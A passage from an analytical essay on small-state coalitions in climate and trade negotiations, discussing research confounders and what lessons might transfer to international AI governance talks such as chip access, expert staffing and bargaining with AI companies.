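Suppose, with invented numbers, that members of a climate coalition score 50 on average and non-members score 45. Membership seems to add 5 points. But if members are also more vulnerable to climate change, and vulnerability alone adds 10 points, we would expect them to score 55 without the coalition, so membership appears to have lowered their score by 5. If they are also poorer, and poverty lowers scores by 12 points, we would expect them to score only 43, so membership appears to have raised their score by 7. Each correction reverses the answer, and members may differ in other ways that nobody has measured.

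Diplomatic skill may explain some of the success credited to coalitions. Tuvalu was among the most active islands in the climate talks, and Betzold and colleagues attribute this to its chief negotiator, Ian Fry, a former Greenpeace activist born in Australia. He might have been just as active without the Alliance of Small Island States. Klock and Castro (2022) study how poor countries use outside experts and experienced negotiators to make up for small delegations. A government that recruits such people may also be more likely to join a coalition and use it well. Brazil and India had likewise invested heavily in trade diplomats before they led the G22.

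A state may also join a coalition because its earlier attempts failed, which would make membership look harmful. LSE (2013) points out a similar problem in bargaining between EU governments, where a country may speak often because it is losing. A researcher who treats frequent speeches as a sign of influence would then rank the losers highest.

Comparing the same country across different subjects avoids part of the problem. Papua New Guinea could rely on the Alliance over adaptation but not over forests, while its size and its diplomats stayed the same. But the two subjects differ in other ways, and it spoke alone on forests because it disagreed with its allies. Countries have less choice about membership when it follows from geography, as in the UN's African Group, though African countries also have much else in common.

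A researcher could set up a better study of AI talks, because some countries have signed the WAICO agreement and many similar ones have not. By recording now what each government wants from the talks, the researcher could compare in a few years how far the two groups have moved towards China's positions, and how much computing power, training and money each has received. The signatories would still have chosen to sign, so they may have differed from the other countries already, but the researcher would have a record of what each government wanted at the start of the study.

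### What should carry over to AI

Small states almost certainly lack staff for AI talks, as they do for trade talks. AI is at least as technical as trade, and few small foreign ministries have anyone who can judge a safety test or a contract for computing power. A coalition with a shared team of specialists would help them, especially if the specialists did not all work for its largest member. Access to small, closed meetings also matters in both kinds of talks. During the closed talks on autonomous weapons in November, a state without a delegate or a trusted ally inside could only wait for the result.

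The last row of the example may also apply. The International Institute for Peace's *Beyond Great Powers* (2026) describes a Forum of Small States at the UN that brings together more than 100 countries, so small states have a place to organise without a large leader. They would still have to compromise among themselves and would need money for the experts that a large state can supply.

The power to block a deal is less likely to carry over from trade talks to AI talks. The United States and the EU wanted new trade agreements, so they stood to lose something from a refusal. The governments and companies that lead in AI can often do without a global agreement, and some prefer not to have one, so they may lose nothing if poorer countries walk out. Votes help only in some forums. FIIA's *Alternative Ways of Global Governance* notes that small states have traditionally relied on formal organisations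 such as the UN, where each has one vote. The AI summits and Pax Silica have no such votes.

Two countries and a few firms also hold far more of the relevant power than any party did in trade. If the suppliers in the example had a weight of 180 instead of 20, the outcome would be 88.4 if the small states were unorganised and 85 if they had their own bloc. Organising would gain them about 3 points instead of 15.

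Leaders and followers in AI coalitions will probably find it harder to resist separate deals than those in climate coalitions. A stable climate benefits every country, including one that abandons its allies, so nobody can offer it to a single government as a reward. But a government can license chips to one country and refuse them to its neighbour. Offers of this kind broke up trade coalitions, and they may be even more tempting to a government that badly needs computing power.

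The islands' moral authority has no close equivalent in AI talks either. Scientists can say which countries the rising sea will flood first, and in Weiler's data the vulnerable countries did better than expected for their wealth. There is no accepted list of the countries AI endangers most. Some governments expect job losses, others fear cyberattacks, and many worry more about being left without the technology.

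Still, a country without advanced AI may have something else the leaders want. Snidal, Hale and colleagues (2024), in *The power of the “weak” and international organizations*, define weakness as a lack of power in one or more respects, not only in material resources, so a state can be weak in one respect and strong in another. A coalition can bargain by withholding minerals, cheap electricity or access to large numbers of future customers, as long as its members don't make separate deals.

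Trade coalitions bargained with governments that set their own tariffs and subsidies. In AI, companies decide what to build, whom to serve and what to charge, except where the law restricts them. A coalition that persuades the US or Chinese government to accept an agreement still depends on that government to impose it on its companies. Developing countries could also bargain with the companies directly, by buying computing time and models together and insisting on the right to move their data to a competitor. Ten health ministries could sign a joint contract without a UN vote or consensus among 193 states, but each would have to refuse any company that offered it a better price for signing alone.
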